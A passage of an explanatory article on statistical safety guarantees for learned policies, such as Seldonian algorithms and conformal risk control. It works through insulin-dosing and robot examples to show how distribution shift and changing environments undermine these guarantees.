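# Distribution shift and failed assumptions in high-confidence safety guarantees

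## What a high-confidence safety guarantee says and what it assumes

A high-confidence safety guarantee is a statistical statement about a system that has learned its behaviour from data. A typical guarantee is that, with 95% confidence, the system causes harm in at most 5% of cases. Engineers derive it by testing the system on held-out data, meaning records not used in training. The 5% is a limit on the probability that any single case ends in harm, and the 95% is needed because the records are a sample, which may by chance contain fewer harmful cases than is representative.

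Much of the work on these guarantees comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, such as how much insulin to inject before a meal. The form with two percentages is older. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) traces it to Valiant's work on classification, where it is called "probably approximately correct". A recent example is *SMC-ES* (2026), a method for designing control policies. It guarantees, with confidence of at least 1 − δ, that the policy will break a safety constraint, or earn less than a declared minimum, in at most a fraction ε of scenarios.

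All of these are *conditional guarantees*: they are proved under stated assumptions, and the proofs don't cover what happens if an assumption is false. The most vulnerable assumption is that deployment will resemble the data. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the probabilities that produced the data and those in deployment. Such a shift can push the real harm rate well above the stated limit even if the proof is correct.

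### The Seldonian framework

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) set out the Seldonian framework, which most of this literature builds on. A revised version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The framework is named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

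The preprint criticises standard learning algorithms for leaving the user to prevent harm. Such an algorithm searches for the policy with the highest score on some objective. A user who wants to rule out a harmful behaviour has to build that into the objective, usually as a weighted penalty, and guess the weight. In the preprint's artificial hiring example, the right weight was about 4.9. Half that weight allowed far more discrimination than the user wanted, and double reduced accuracy with no benefit. Finding the right weight was possible only because the data were invented and more could be generated at will.

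A Seldonian algorithm lets the user state the limit directly. Write D for the data, a for the algorithm and a(D) for the policy that the algorithm returns when it runs on D. Let g measure undesirable behaviour, with values above zero meaning "unsafe". The designer of the algorithm must then ensure that

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The *harm ceiling* is the largest rate of harm that the guarantee allows. If it is 5%, g is the policy's true harm rate minus 0.05. The *failure allowance*, δ, is the largest allowed probability of accepting an unsafe policy. D is the only random quantity in the formula, so the probability is over draws of the data, not over patients or days of use.

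The usual algorithm of this kind works in four steps.

1. It splits the data into two parts. In the preprint's regression algorithms, 20% go to the first part and 80% to the second.
2. It searches the first part for a *candidate policy*, one that scores well on the objective and looks likely to pass the coming test.
3. It runs a *safety test* on the second part, computing an upper bound on the candidate's g that holds with confidence 1 − δ.
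4. If the bound is at or below zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found", and the *fallback policy*, the existing and trusted rule, stays in use.

The split matters because, among many policies with imperfect estimates, the one that looks safest probably owes part of its apparent safety to chance. If an algorithm tests every policy in a set on the same records and may return any that pass, the probability of returning an unsafe one can rise to δ times the size of the set. With δ at 0.05 and twenty unsafe policies, that limit is 100%, which gives no protection. Testing a single candidate on records the search did not use keeps the limit at δ, however careless the search was.

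"No solution found" (NSF) counts as a safe output, so an algorithm that always returned it would satisfy the formula. (The preprint prints the condition as g(NSF) > 0, but its remark that such an algorithm is Seldonian requires the opposite sign.) Allowing this output limits the framework to problems that have a fallback. The algorithm needs it because, as UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page explains, a user may ask for something impossible, or for very high confidence from very little data.

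One acknowledged limit of the framework is that it does not protect against harms the user did not think to define. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) extends the framework to agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar partners.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a policy that sets insulin doses before meals. "Harm" means a day on which the patient's blood sugar falls to a dangerous level. The harm ceiling is 5% of patient-days, and δ, which is chosen separately, is 0.05. The safety test uses 2,000 held-out patient-days, one from each of 2,000 patients, on which the candidate policy set the doses under supervision. Harm occurred on 40 of them, or 2%.

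Two per cent is below five, but the sample may flatter the policy. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how much. Take n independent values, each between 0 and b, with true mean μ and sample mean m. The probability that μ exceeds m by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²/b²). Setting that expression equal to δ and solving for t gives the margin:

t = b √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

Each patient-day here scores 1 for harm and 0 otherwise, so b is 1. With δ = 0.05 the logarithm is about 3.0, and dividing by 4,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The upper bound is 2% + 2.7% = 4.7%, which is under the ceiling, so the policy passes. It would still have passed with 45 harmful days, but a 46th would have raised the bound to just over 5%, and the company would have kept its old dosing rule. The margin shrinks slowly, since halving it takes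 four times as many records.

Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it holds for every distribution on the stated range. For yes-or-no outcomes, an exact binomial calculation on the same 40 days gives an upper bound of about 2.6%. Using a more conservative bound can require far more data. In the hiring example, Thomas and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm that had to keep the difference in average prediction error between two groups of applicants below 0.1. The version using Hoeffding's inequality needed around 500,000 training records to return a solution more than half the time, while the version using Student's t-test needed around 1,500 and still kept its error rate below δ.

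The t-test gets its tighter bound by treating the sample mean as normally distributed, which is roughly true for large samples but almost never exactly true. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm that relies on such an approximation *quasi-Seldonian*. Most practical versions are of this kind, so their guarantees already depend on one assumption before deployment is considered.

### Testing a new policy on old data

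The company in the example had already let its candidate dose 2,000 people. Often nobody wants to do that before a test, so the available data is a log of days on which another rule, the *behaviour policy*, chose the doses. *Importance weights* turn that log into evidence about the candidate.

Write b(a | s) for the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in situation s, and c(a | s) for the candidate's probability of the same action. For one decision the weight is

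w = c(a | s) / b(a | s).

A record counts double if the candidate would take the recorded action twice as often as the behaviour policy did. The log contains action a with probability b(a | s), so multiplying by the weight c(a | s)/b(a | s) replaces that probability with the candidate's, c(a | s). The weighted average of harm in the log therefore has the same expected value as the plain average of harm under the candidate. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) use this identity in *Conformal Policy Control* to estimate the risk of an optimised policy from a safe policy's data. They point out that the agent has both sets of action probabilities because it makes the change itself. How the world responds to an action is unknown, but the method does not need that information as long as the response stays the same.

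Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old rule gave a higher dose on 20% of days and a lower dose on 80%, while the candidate would give them on 40% and 60%. Higher-dose days get a weight of 0.40/0.20 = 2, and lower-dose days get a weight of 0.60/0.80 = 0.75. The log has 400 higher-dose days with 14 harms and 1,600 lower-dose days with 16 harms, so the rate under the old rule is 30 harms in 2,000 days, or 1.5%. The weighted total is 14 × 2 + 16 × 0.75 = 40 harms, which gives an estimated rate of 2% for the candidate without using it on any patient.

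The estimate is the same as in the supervised trial, but the policy now fails the test. A harmful day can now score as much as 2, so b in Hoeffding's formula is 2, which doubles the margin to 5.5 percentage points and raises the upper bound to 7.5%. To pass with an estimate of 2%, the company would need about 6,700 logged days. Reusing old data spares patients the risk of an untested policy, but the same number of days gives a weaker guarantee.

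Many policies make a chain of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. Ozisik and Thomas (2020), in *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, give the weight for a whole record H of T decisions as a product:

w(H) = [c(a₁ | s₁) / b(a₁ | s₁)] × [c(a₂ | s₂) / b(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [c(a_T | s_T) / b(a_T | s_T)].

The probability of a record also depends on how the patient's body reacts to each dose, but the probabilities of those reactions are the same under either policy and cancel out of the ratio. The remaining product can become very large when there are many decisions. A common remedy, weighted importance sampling, divides each weight by the average weight in the data. Ozisik and Thomas note that it works better in practice and needs less data, but it biases the estimate. It also makes the values from different records depend on one another,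 so Hoeffding's inequality, which requires independent values, doesn't apply.

The formulas require the log to contain correct values of b(a | s), because a wrong value makes every weight that uses it wrong. If the behaviour policy never took an action that the candidate would take, the ratio divides by zero and the log holds no information about that action. *Coverage* rules this out. It means that the data contain every action, in every situation, that the candidate policy may take.

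### The diabetes experiment

Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on insulin dosing in simulation. Their policy used a standard formula for the dose before a meal: blood glucose minus its target, divided by a constant CF, plus the size of the meal divided by a constant CR. Doctors have to tune both constants to each patient. If CR is too low, the doses are too large and blood sugar drops too far (hypoglycaemia). Severe episodes can triple a patient's five-year mortality. If CR is too high, blood sugar stays too high, which is also harmful but much less dangerous.

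The patient was one virtual adult in a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials for pre-clinical testing. The authors assumed that a diabetologist had proposed a range of settings, with CR between 8.5 and 11 and CF between 10 and 15. They chose this range to include both near-optimal and dangerous settings. Each simulated day used one pair drawn at random from the range. The algorithm could then switch to any of 27 narrower ranges, each with a quarter of the original area, provided that, with high confidence, the switch would not make low blood sugar more prevalent. This constraint compares the new policy with the old one, whereas the worked example uses a fixed ceiling. According to the preprint, changing from one form to the other is straightforward.

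With only 27 candidates, the authors did not split the data. They tested every candidate on the same days and divided the failure allowance of 0.05 among 28 bounds, one for each candidate and one for the original range, or about 0.0018 each. The chance that at least one bound fails is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is 0.05. The importance weights were also simple, because a narrow range has four times the probability density of the original inside its borders and none outside. After a correction in the estimator, the calculation amounts to averaging the days whose settings fell inside the candidate's range, about 45 of the 180. The authors also used an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise. The bounds came from the t-test, which makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian.

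Without the safety constraint, the algorithm always returned the range with the best estimated score. Over 200 trials, this unconstrained version often chose settings that increased hypoglycaemia, although its objective penalised low blood sugar. It needed about 75 days of data before it was safe in 95% of trials. The constrained version never chose such settings. It sometimes found an improvement after one month, often did from about 100 to 150 days, and almost always did by six months. Without the approximate model, it made some unsafe choices, with a probability well below 0.05. The version of the paper in *Science* reports the same pattern, again with no unsafe change in 200 trials.

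No failures in 200 trials at a given amount of data is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below the allowed rate. The added waiting time was also modest. But the same simulator produced the data and stood in for deployment. The virtual patient did not age or change diet, the algorithm was given the exact probability of every setting, and every candidate lay inside the range already tried. Apart from the normal approximation, the assumptions held because the researchers had built them into the experiment. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the statistics work with a realistic amount of data, but it doesn't show how often a real clinic would satisfy the assumptions. Thomas and colleagues write in the *Science* version that neither algorithm is meant for direct clinical use.

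### What the failure allowance does not measure

δ limits a long-run frequency. At 95% confidence, if one could draw the whole data set again many times and run the algorithm on each, at most about 5% of the runs would return an unsafe policy. This does not mean that the released policy has a 95% chance of being safe, even when every assumption is true. A particular policy's harm rate is either above the ceiling or not, so the "probability" that it is safe is 0 or 1, as Thomas and colleagues point out in their supplement.

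That count includes the runs that return no policy. Only released policies affect people, and the unsafe share of those can be much higher than δ. Suppose many companies test a total of 1,000 candidate policies, each on its own held-out data, and 900 of them are unsafe. A test with δ = 0.05 passes up to 45 of the 900 on average. If 45 pass, along with half of the 100 safe candidates (the other half fail because their margins are too wide), then 45 of the 95 released policies, or 47%, are unsafe, even though the test's error rate is within δ.

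In general, if a fraction u of candidates is unsafe and a safe one passes with probability p, the unsafe share of releases can be as high as uδ / (uδ + (1 − u)p). With only 100 unsafe candidates in the thousand, and half of the 900 safe ones passing, this maximum falls to about 1%. The guarantee doesn't include u or p, so a regulator who wants to know how many approved systems are unsafe also needs an idea of how good the candidates were.

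The 47% is a worst case. It requires unsafe policies that sit just above the ceiling and a test that passes them as often as its guarantee allows. The Hoeffding test in the worked example passes them far less often. A policy with a true harm rate of exactly 5% would produce 45 or fewer harmful days in 2,000 less than once in a million tries. Because the test is loose, it needs more data, but this also keeps its actual error rate well below the allowed rate. A sharper test gives up most of that margin.

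### Guarantees about average risk

A neighbouring family of methods, called conformal, makes a different kind of statement. Conformal risk control starts from a setting λ that makes a system more cautious as it rises, and from a loss that can only fall as λ rises. It picks the least cautious setting at which the average loss on past data, slightly adjusted upwards, is still within a tolerance α. The result is a guarantee about the expected loss on the next case:

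E[ loss on the next case ] ≤ α.

The guarantee assumes that the past cases and the next one are *exchangeable*, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one unchanging source are exchangeable.

A hypothetical alarm warns patients of risky days, and each dangerous day it misses counts as a loss of 1. At one setting, it has 40 misses in 2,000 days. The adjustment adds one imaginary miss and one imaginary day, which gives 41/2,001, or 2.05%. Hoeffding's bound gave 4.7% for the same counts. The conformal figure is much tighter because it supports a weaker statement: the expectation averages over draws of the past data as well as over the next case, so low risk on some draws can offset high risk on others.

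Suppose a procedure leads to a harm rate of 1% for 90% of data draws and 30% for the other 10%. The average harm rate is 3.9%, which satisfies a 5% limit on average risk, but the procedure exceeds 5% twice as often as a δ of 0.05 allows. Conversely, a harm rate of 4% for 95% of draws and 60% for the rest respects δ but averages 6.8%. Prinster and colleagues conclude that neither kind of guarantee strictly dominates the other. The high-probability guarantee seems a better fit for an insulin policy that one clinic will install once, because the clinic gets a single draw and cannot average over the others.

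A Seldonian algorithm certifies the policy it returns or returns nothing. Conformal policy control instead regulates an optimised policy that might be unsafe. It keeps that policy close to a trusted one by capping the ratio between their action probabilities at a level computed from the trusted policy's data. It can therefore deploy a restrained version of a policy that would have failed a safety test. It still depends on importance weights and assumes that the environment responds to actions as it did before.

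### The assumptions

Steier advises practitioners to verify the assumptions before applying any guarantee of this type. The assumptions can be hard to find because papers state them in different places. Ozisik and Thomas list coverage as a numbered assumption, while Prinster and colleagues state in a footnote that the environment must be stationary. For the insulin policy, inferring "harm stays below 5%, with 95% confidence" from "40 harmful days in 2,000" requires all of the following assumptions, although numbers 6 to 8 matter only when the test relies on another policy's records.

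1. **Measurement:** the recorded outcome is the harm that people care about, and the records report it correctly.
2. **Sampling:** the records are independent of one another and their scores lie within a known range (or, for a t-test, their mean is close to normally distributed).
3. **Held-out data:** the test records had no influence on the choice of the candidate, and the company does not keep testing new candidates on them until one passes.
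4. **Same population:** the patients in deployment come from the same distribution as the patients in the data.
5. **Stable environment:** patients respond to a given dose as they did when the data were collected, and the policy's own use does not change that response.
6. **Correct action probabilities:** the log gives the true probability with which the behaviour policy chose each recorded dose.
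7. **Coverage:** the data contain every dose, in every situation, that the candidate policy may choose.
8. **No hidden confounder:** no unrecorded factor influenced both the dose and the outcome.
9. **No adversary:** nobody has tampered with the records, and nobody adjusts their behaviour to exploit the policy or its test.

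## When the deployment population differs from the test data

The assumption that the population stays the same can fail even if every patient responds to insulin exactly as before. Suppose that 1,800 of the 2,000 patients in the worked example were adults and 200 were children. (Like all figures in the example, these are invented.) The adults had 9 harmful days (0.5%) and the children had 31 (15.5%). The policy passed its safety test with these 40 harmful days, an overall rate of 2%.

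Now some children's clinics adopt the policy. If the sample rates are the true ones and c is the share of children among all patients, the overall harm rate is

0.5% × (1 − c) + 15.5% × c = 0.5% + 15% × c.

The harm rate is 2% when children make up 10% of patients, reaches the 5% ceiling when they make up 30%, and rises to 8% when they make up 50%. The 95% confidence level does not protect against this, because it only accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample from the old population, and the clinics serve a different one. More test data from the old population would not help either, since it would only bring the upper bound closer to 2%.

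A company that recorded age can do better by dividing the failure allowance equally between adults and children and computing an exact binomial upper bound for each group, which gives about 0.9% for adults and 21.3% for children. Both bounds hold together with 95% confidence, so the company can combine them for any mix of patients. The combined bound stays under the ceiling until children make up about 20% of patients. The true rate would allow 30%, but the bound allows less because the company tested only 200 children. The company could also release the policy only for adults and leave children on the fallback policy, so that the mix would no longer matter.

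### Kinds of shift

This repair works because only the proportions of the groups changed. Other shifts leave different things unchanged, and the correction depends on what stays the same. In the table, X is what the company records about a case before the outcome, Y is the outcome or correct answer, and T is the group a person belongs to. P stands for probabilities in the data and Q for probabilities in deployment.

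| Kind of shift | What changes | What must stay the same | What the correction needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each X occurs | The outcomes for a given X | The ratio Q(X)/P(X) |
| Label-prior shift | How often each Y occurs | The cases that go with a given Y | The ratio Q(Y)/P(Y) |
| Demographic shift | The share of each group T | Everything within each group | The ratio Q(T)/P(T), or limits on the shares |
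| Conditional shift | The outcomes for a given X | Nothing in particular | Outcomes from deployment, or an assumed limit on the change |

The ratios are importance weights, here comparing two populations instead of two policies. The data must contain every kind of case that will occur in deployment. If the company had tested no children, it would have no records of children to weight.

For a covariate shift, the company can estimate the ratio from deployment records that don't yet have outcomes, which are usually easy to collect. A label-prior shift is typical of diagnosis. During an epidemic, more people have the disease, but their symptoms are the same as before. Correcting for this shift requires the new prevalence. The company can't use this correction when Y is the harm itself, because it would need the harm rate in deployment, which is what it is trying to find out.

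Conditional shift is the hardest to repair. Suppose a supplier changes the insulin formulation so that the same dose acts faster. The patients arriving at the clinic look the same as before, so every weight based on X equals 1 and reweighting leaves the estimate unchanged. *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) explains why its bound has to assume covariate shift. Without some assumption about the outcomes for a given input, the bound needs an extra term that cannot be identified from deployment data without outcomes.

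The kind of shift also depends on what the records contain. If the company never recorded age or anything related to it, an influx of children would be a conditional shift, because patients with identical records would now have a higher risk than before. The company could not correct for this by reweighting, as it could have if it had recorded age.

### Shifty

*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier et al., 2022) introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for cases where the mix of groups will change and no deployment data exist at training time. Its guarantees concern fairness, which can change with the population just as the harm rate can. For example, a lending model might approve men and women equally often overall because it favours women among young applicants and men among older ones. If the applicants become older on average, the two biases no longer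 cancel out.

Their definition of demographic shift has two conditions. At least one group's share must change, and within each group the distribution of everything else must stay the same:

Q(T = t) ≠ P(T = t) for some group t,

Q(X, Y | T = t) = P(X, Y | T = t) for every group t.

The second condition is the one that makes a repair possible. It implies that, for any quantity h measured on each record, such as 1 for a harmful day and 0 otherwise,

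E_Q[ h ] = E_P[ (Q(T)/P(T)) × h ].

If the user knows each group's share of the deployment population, Shifty reweights the records and runs the usual test. Otherwise, the user gives an interval for each share, and Shifty searches all mixes within those intervals for the one with the highest upper bound. It returns a model only if that bound passes the test.

Suppose the insulin company expects children to make up between 5% and 20% of patients. The worst case is 20%, which gives each child's record a weight of 0.20/0.10 = 2 and each adult's a weight of 0.80/0.90 = 0.89. The weighted total is 31 × 2 + 9 × 0.89 = 70 harmful days, an estimated rate of 3.5%. A t-test adds a margin of about 0.9 points, so the bound is 4.4% and the policy passes. If the interval extends to 25%, the estimate is 4.25%, the bound is 5.4% and the fallback policy stays in use. A wider interval is therefore safer, but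 it can lead the company to reject policies that would have been acceptable for the actual mix of patients.

Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the Adult Census data, where a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and on Brazilian university entrance exams. Existing methods produced models that were unfair after the shift, but Shifty did not. Each setting had only 25 trials, which is few for checking a 5% failure allowance, because the true failure rate could be as high as 11% even if no trial failed. The comparison with existing methods is therefore more informative than Shifty's own failure rate. The researchers also imposed the shifts themselves, so behaviour within each group stayed the same by construction.

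Two teams repeated the work in 2023. One of them, Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, reran the original code in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*. They got results close to the published ones, though an exact comparison was difficult because the original paper reported its results only in figures. They confirmed that Shifty reliably keeps its fairness guarantee, but could not verify the claim that, with enough data, it does so without losing accuracy. Shifty and its competitors used different classifiers and optimisation methods, so a difference in accuracy might not come from the guarantee.

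In *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) extended the Shifty experiments with a new dataset and another type of classifier. According to the summary published with their code, Shifty never returned an unfair model, and it was about 3% less accurate than the other fairness algorithms. They found too little evidence that more training data stops Shifty from returning "no solution found". The safety claim held up well in this reproduction, but users will probably lose some accuracy and may wait a long time for a solution.

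### Software tested on the wrong mix of demands

Engineers who certify safety-critical software call the mix of demands that a system meets in use its operational profile. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* gives an example in which a long run of tests without a failure supports a claim with 99% confidence. The example assumes, among other things, that failures are recorded perfectly and that each test case occurs with the same probability in testing as in operation.

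In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, Bishop (2002) addressed violations of the second assumption by rescaling the bound on the failure rate according to changes in how often each segment of the code runs. In some cases, he could derive a maximum failure rate for any change of profile. For systems that act on demand, such as the protection systems that shut down a plant, Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) showed in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* how to estimate the confidence bound when the proportions of each class of demand differ between testing and use.

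A short calculation shows what is at stake in the simplest case, where no test has failed. Let nᵢ be the number of tests from class i and pᵢ the share of that class in operation. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability of failure per demand is at most

ln(1/δ) × (the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ).

In the worst case, all the remaining faults are in the class that was tested least relative to its use. Suppose a system passes all 3,000 tests, 300 of them from a rare class, and δ is 0.05. If that class also makes up 10% of real demands, the bound on the failure rate is 3.0 × 0.1/300, or 0.1%. If it makes up 30%, the same test results give a bound of 0.3%, which is three times as high.

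### Guarantees for every population within a stated distance

Often nobody can predict which groups will grow. Researchers can instead prove the guarantee for every deployment distribution within some distance of the test distribution. The simplest measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The probability of harm can therefore rise by at most this distance from testing to deployment.

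Raising the share of children from 10% to 30% is a shift of 20 percentage points in total variation. A bound that uses only this number puts the harm rate at up to 2% + 20 points = 22%, while the true rate is 5%. The bound has to cover the case where the 20% of patients who are replaced would never have suffered harm and their replacements always do. In fact, the adults who left had a risk of 0.5% and the children who replaced them had a risk of 15.5%, so the rate rose by 20% of 15 points, which is 3 points. The bound is 17 points too high because it assumes nothing about the risks of the two groups. The company's Hoeffding bound was already 4.7%, so this method leaves room for a shift of only 0.3 points, such as a rise in the share of children from 10% to 10.3%.

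Total variation belongs to a family of measures called *f-divergences*. Each one is the average, over the old data, of a function f of the importance weight:

D_f(Q, P) = E_P[ f(Q(x)/P(x)) ],

where f is convex and f(1) = 0. Choosing f(z) = ½|z − 1| gives the total variation distance. Other choices penalise very large weights more heavily.

Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, use such a distance to monitor robots that engineers designed in a simulator. Their method predicts the rest of a robot's movement and uses past prediction errors to bound the next one. Let K be the number of past errors and α the allowed probability that the next error exceeds the bound. Without a shift, the bound is the quantile of the past errors at level (1 + 1/K)(1 − α). For a total variation distance of up to ε, their formulas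 reduce to the level

(1 + 1/K)(1 − α + ε).

With α at 5%, a shift of 3 points raises the level from just above 95% to just above 98%. The method then needs at least 49 past errors instead of 19. The level cannot exceed 100%, so at a shift of 5 points there is no finite bound, however much data the engineers collect. This type of guarantee therefore gives a finite bound only when the shift is smaller than the allowed error probability.

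Gokavarapu and colleagues get more from an assumption of smoothness. They use the Wasserstein distance ρ, which is the average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution of inputs into the other. If a unit change in the input can change the expected loss by at most L, then

risk in deployment ≤ risk in the data + ρ × L.

Suppose that every adult weighs 75 kg and every child 35 kg. Replacing 20% of the patients, all adults, with children changes the weight by 40 kg for each replacement, so ρ is 20% of 40 kg, or 8 kg. If the risk of harm changes by at most 0.5 points per kilogram, it rises by at most 4 points, and the bound is 6%, far below 22%.

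L is hard to find. Gokavarapu and colleagues compute it from the model and the loss function, but in their proof they overlook that the probability of each outcome also varies with the input. If an alarm never sounds, for example, its output doesn't depend on the patient, so their L is zero and the formula would rule out any rise in missed dangerous days. But such an alarm misses every dangerous day, and children have more of them. A valid bound also requires knowing how fast the outcome probabilities change with the input, which nobody can determine from the model's parameters.

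Someone must also supply the distance. Zhao and colleagues assume that the user knows an upper limit on it, while Gokavarapu and colleagues let the user choose it or estimate it from samples with a stated confidence. An estimate requires deployment data, and a company that has such data can often get a tighter answer by reweighting its records directly. If the company chooses the number instead, the guarantee depends on a judgement that is hard to check. A hospital that can say whether more than a fifth of its patients are children would still struggle to say whether its patients are within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the test population. When the likely shift has a known structure, stating limits on group shares seems the better choice for both reasons.

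### What reweighting repaired in an experiment

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared repairs for two kinds of shift in systems that answer a request only when they seem reliable enough and otherwise hand it over, for example to a human. The certificate sets a minimum for precision, the share of answered requests that the system gets right. The minimum here was 90%. The shift experiments used five trained models, with 30 repetitions each, on a set of user requests, some of which fall outside the system's scope.

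In the first experiment, the researchers changed the proportion of requests that were out of scope, which is a label-prior shift. When the proportion reached 30%, precision under the old certificate fell to 75.3%. Reweighting with the exact ratios restored precision to 93.5%, but the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. The theoretical guarantee for this correction assumes the ratios are known. With estimated ratios, the system answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, still below the certified minimum.

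For the conditional shift, the researchers turned a fraction of the confident, correct answers into errors. They left the requests unchanged, so reweighting could not correct the shift. At a severity of 5%, recalibrating on freshly labelled deployment data restored precision to 91.3%, with the system answering about half of the requests. At 10%, no repetition produced a certificate. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Even when a monitor detects a shift, users have already received the answers given before the alarm.

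Certifying every group separately, as the insulin company did, avoids the need to know the mix, and Priye and colleagues calculated how many test cases it takes. Suppose the true error rate is 5% and the certificate must show that it is below 10%. With a failure allowance of 5%, one group needs 179 answered test cases for an 80% chance of passing. If fifty groups share that allowance, each needs 450, or 22,500 in total. With a smaller safety margin, where the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. Small groups with a risk near the ceiling are therefore the least likely to get their own certificate, although they need one most.

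### New patients in a diabetes simulator

Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, ran a test much like the running example. They trained policies to recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated patients, using eight "safe" reinforcement learning algorithms, which limit the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour during training. The test covered three treatment settings (type 1 diabetes, and type 2 with and without an insulin pump) and three age groups. For each of the nine combinations, they trained a policy on one patient and tested it on nine others. The patients differed in traits the policy could not observe, such as insulin sensitivity.

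The researchers wanted blood glucose to stay in the target range more than 80% of the time and a risk index, which penalises low glucose most, to stay below 5. Seven of the eight algorithms met both limits on the training patients but missed both on new patients, whose time in range was 8 to 13 percentage points lower. With constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, time in range fell from 87.3% to 76.7% and the risk index rose from 4.1 to 5.7. The eighth algorithm performed badly on both groups.

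Training on a single patient is an extreme case, and these algorithms do not run a safety test on held-out patients. A test on 2,000 varied patients would have exposed most of this failure before release. Still, the experiment shows that satisfying a safety constraint in training gave very little assurance of safety for other patients, even those in the same age group with the same type of diabetes.

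Kwon and colleagues then added a *shield*, a separate program that checks the policy's recommendations as it runs. The shield uses a learned model, adapted to the individual patient, to forecast blood glucose after each likely action, and it makes actions with dangerous forecasts less probable. Below 60 mg/dL, it blocks insulin and orders carbohydrates regardless of the forecast. For type 2 patients with a pump, the shield raised time in range by 14.2 points for one algorithm and 13.5 for another, the gains highlighted in the abstract. The other gains were smaller. The reported average for type 1 is about 6 points, which matches the detailed results only if the two algorithms that did not improve are excluded. The average over all eight is 4.5. Without a pump, the gains ranged from 0.7 to 11.8 points, and glucose became more variable for three algorithms.

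The shield's guarantee is also conditional. Clinicians count glucose below 70 mg/dL as low, and the shield acts on forecasts below 80. If the forecast overestimates glucose by more than 10 mg/dL with probability at most α, an action that the shield permits leads to low glucose with probability at most α. This replaces the assumption about the patient population with one about forecast errors for each new patient. That is probably an improvement, since a clinic can compare forecasts with readings every few hours. The new assumption can still fail when it matters, because unannounced meals and acute stress may invalidate the forecasts, according to the paper. The implementation is also less strict than the theorem, since it makes risky actions less likely without forbidding them and switches the forecasts off when glucose is between 60 and 80.

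### A robot outside its calibrated range

In *BOKBO*, Singh, Happi and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that follow written instructions. The robot's policy generates several candidate actions by adding random noise to one proposal, and a scoring function picks the best. Picking the best candidate gives no protection when all of them are bad, and 8.6% of executed actions broke a safety limit, nearly always by using too much force. BOKBO adds a learned predictor of such violations and does not act when the predicted risk is above a threshold. Conformal risk control sets the threshold, with a limit of 5%. The researchers repeated the procedure on 500 random splits of the data and tested it under four shifts.

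| Test condition | Median violation rate | Splits within the 5% limit | Actions executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 2.7% | 86% | 78% |
| More random policy | 4.1% | 81% | 71% |
| Objects absent from calibration | 3.8% | 78% | 69% |
| A different set of tasks | 4.4% | 79% | 72% |
| Noise above the calibrated range | 8.7% | 34% | 84% |

Three of the shifts weakened the result but kept the median within the limit, while the fourth pushed it over. Calibration had used noise levels from 0.02 to 0.20, and the test used 0.25. Even a level of 0.21 gave a median of 5.4%, and 0.30 gave 11.2%. The refusal rates in the last column are the most worrying part of the table. Under the three milder shifts, the robot refused to act more often than before, as a safety layer should in unfamiliar conditions. When the noise exceeded the calibrated range, the robot refused less often and did more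 harm, so someone monitoring only the refusal rate would have concluded that conditions had improved.

Violation rates could also exceed the 5% limit on new tasks. When Singh and colleagues trained the predictor on seven tasks and tested it on three others, the median violation rates were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. They count the first two as successes, although both are slightly over the limit. Setting a separate threshold for each task helped when the tasks were known in advance. For the worst task, the share of splits within the limit rose from 71% to 93%, while the robot executed 74% of actions instead of 80%.

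Singh and colleagues state the 5% limit for executed actions, but their calibration formula counts violations as a share of all decisions, including refusals. If the robot executes 78% of actions, a 5% limit on all decisions allows a violation rate of 6.4% among the executed ones, even without distribution shift. None of the experiments used a physical robot, whose contact forces and sensors would differ from the simulator's in ways the calibration data do not capture.

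## When the environment changes over time or in response to the policy

The safety test in the insulin example counted 40 harmful days in 2,000 and ignored their dates. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the company spread the 2,000 days evenly over a year in which the harm rate rose steadily from 1% to 3%, because patients were becoming more active and the same dose lowered their blood sugar further. The average is still 2%, so the policy passes. If the trend continues, the harm rate will average 4% over the following year and then exceed the 5% ceiling.

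Hoeffding's inequality still holds here because it requires independent values but allows their means to differ. The upper bound of 4.7% is therefore correct for the average rate over the test year, but applying it to the next year is a mistake. *Non-stationarity*, which is change over time in how the environment responds to actions, is a form of conditional shift, so reweighting by the patients' recorded traits cannot correct for it.

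### Why some limit on change is necessary

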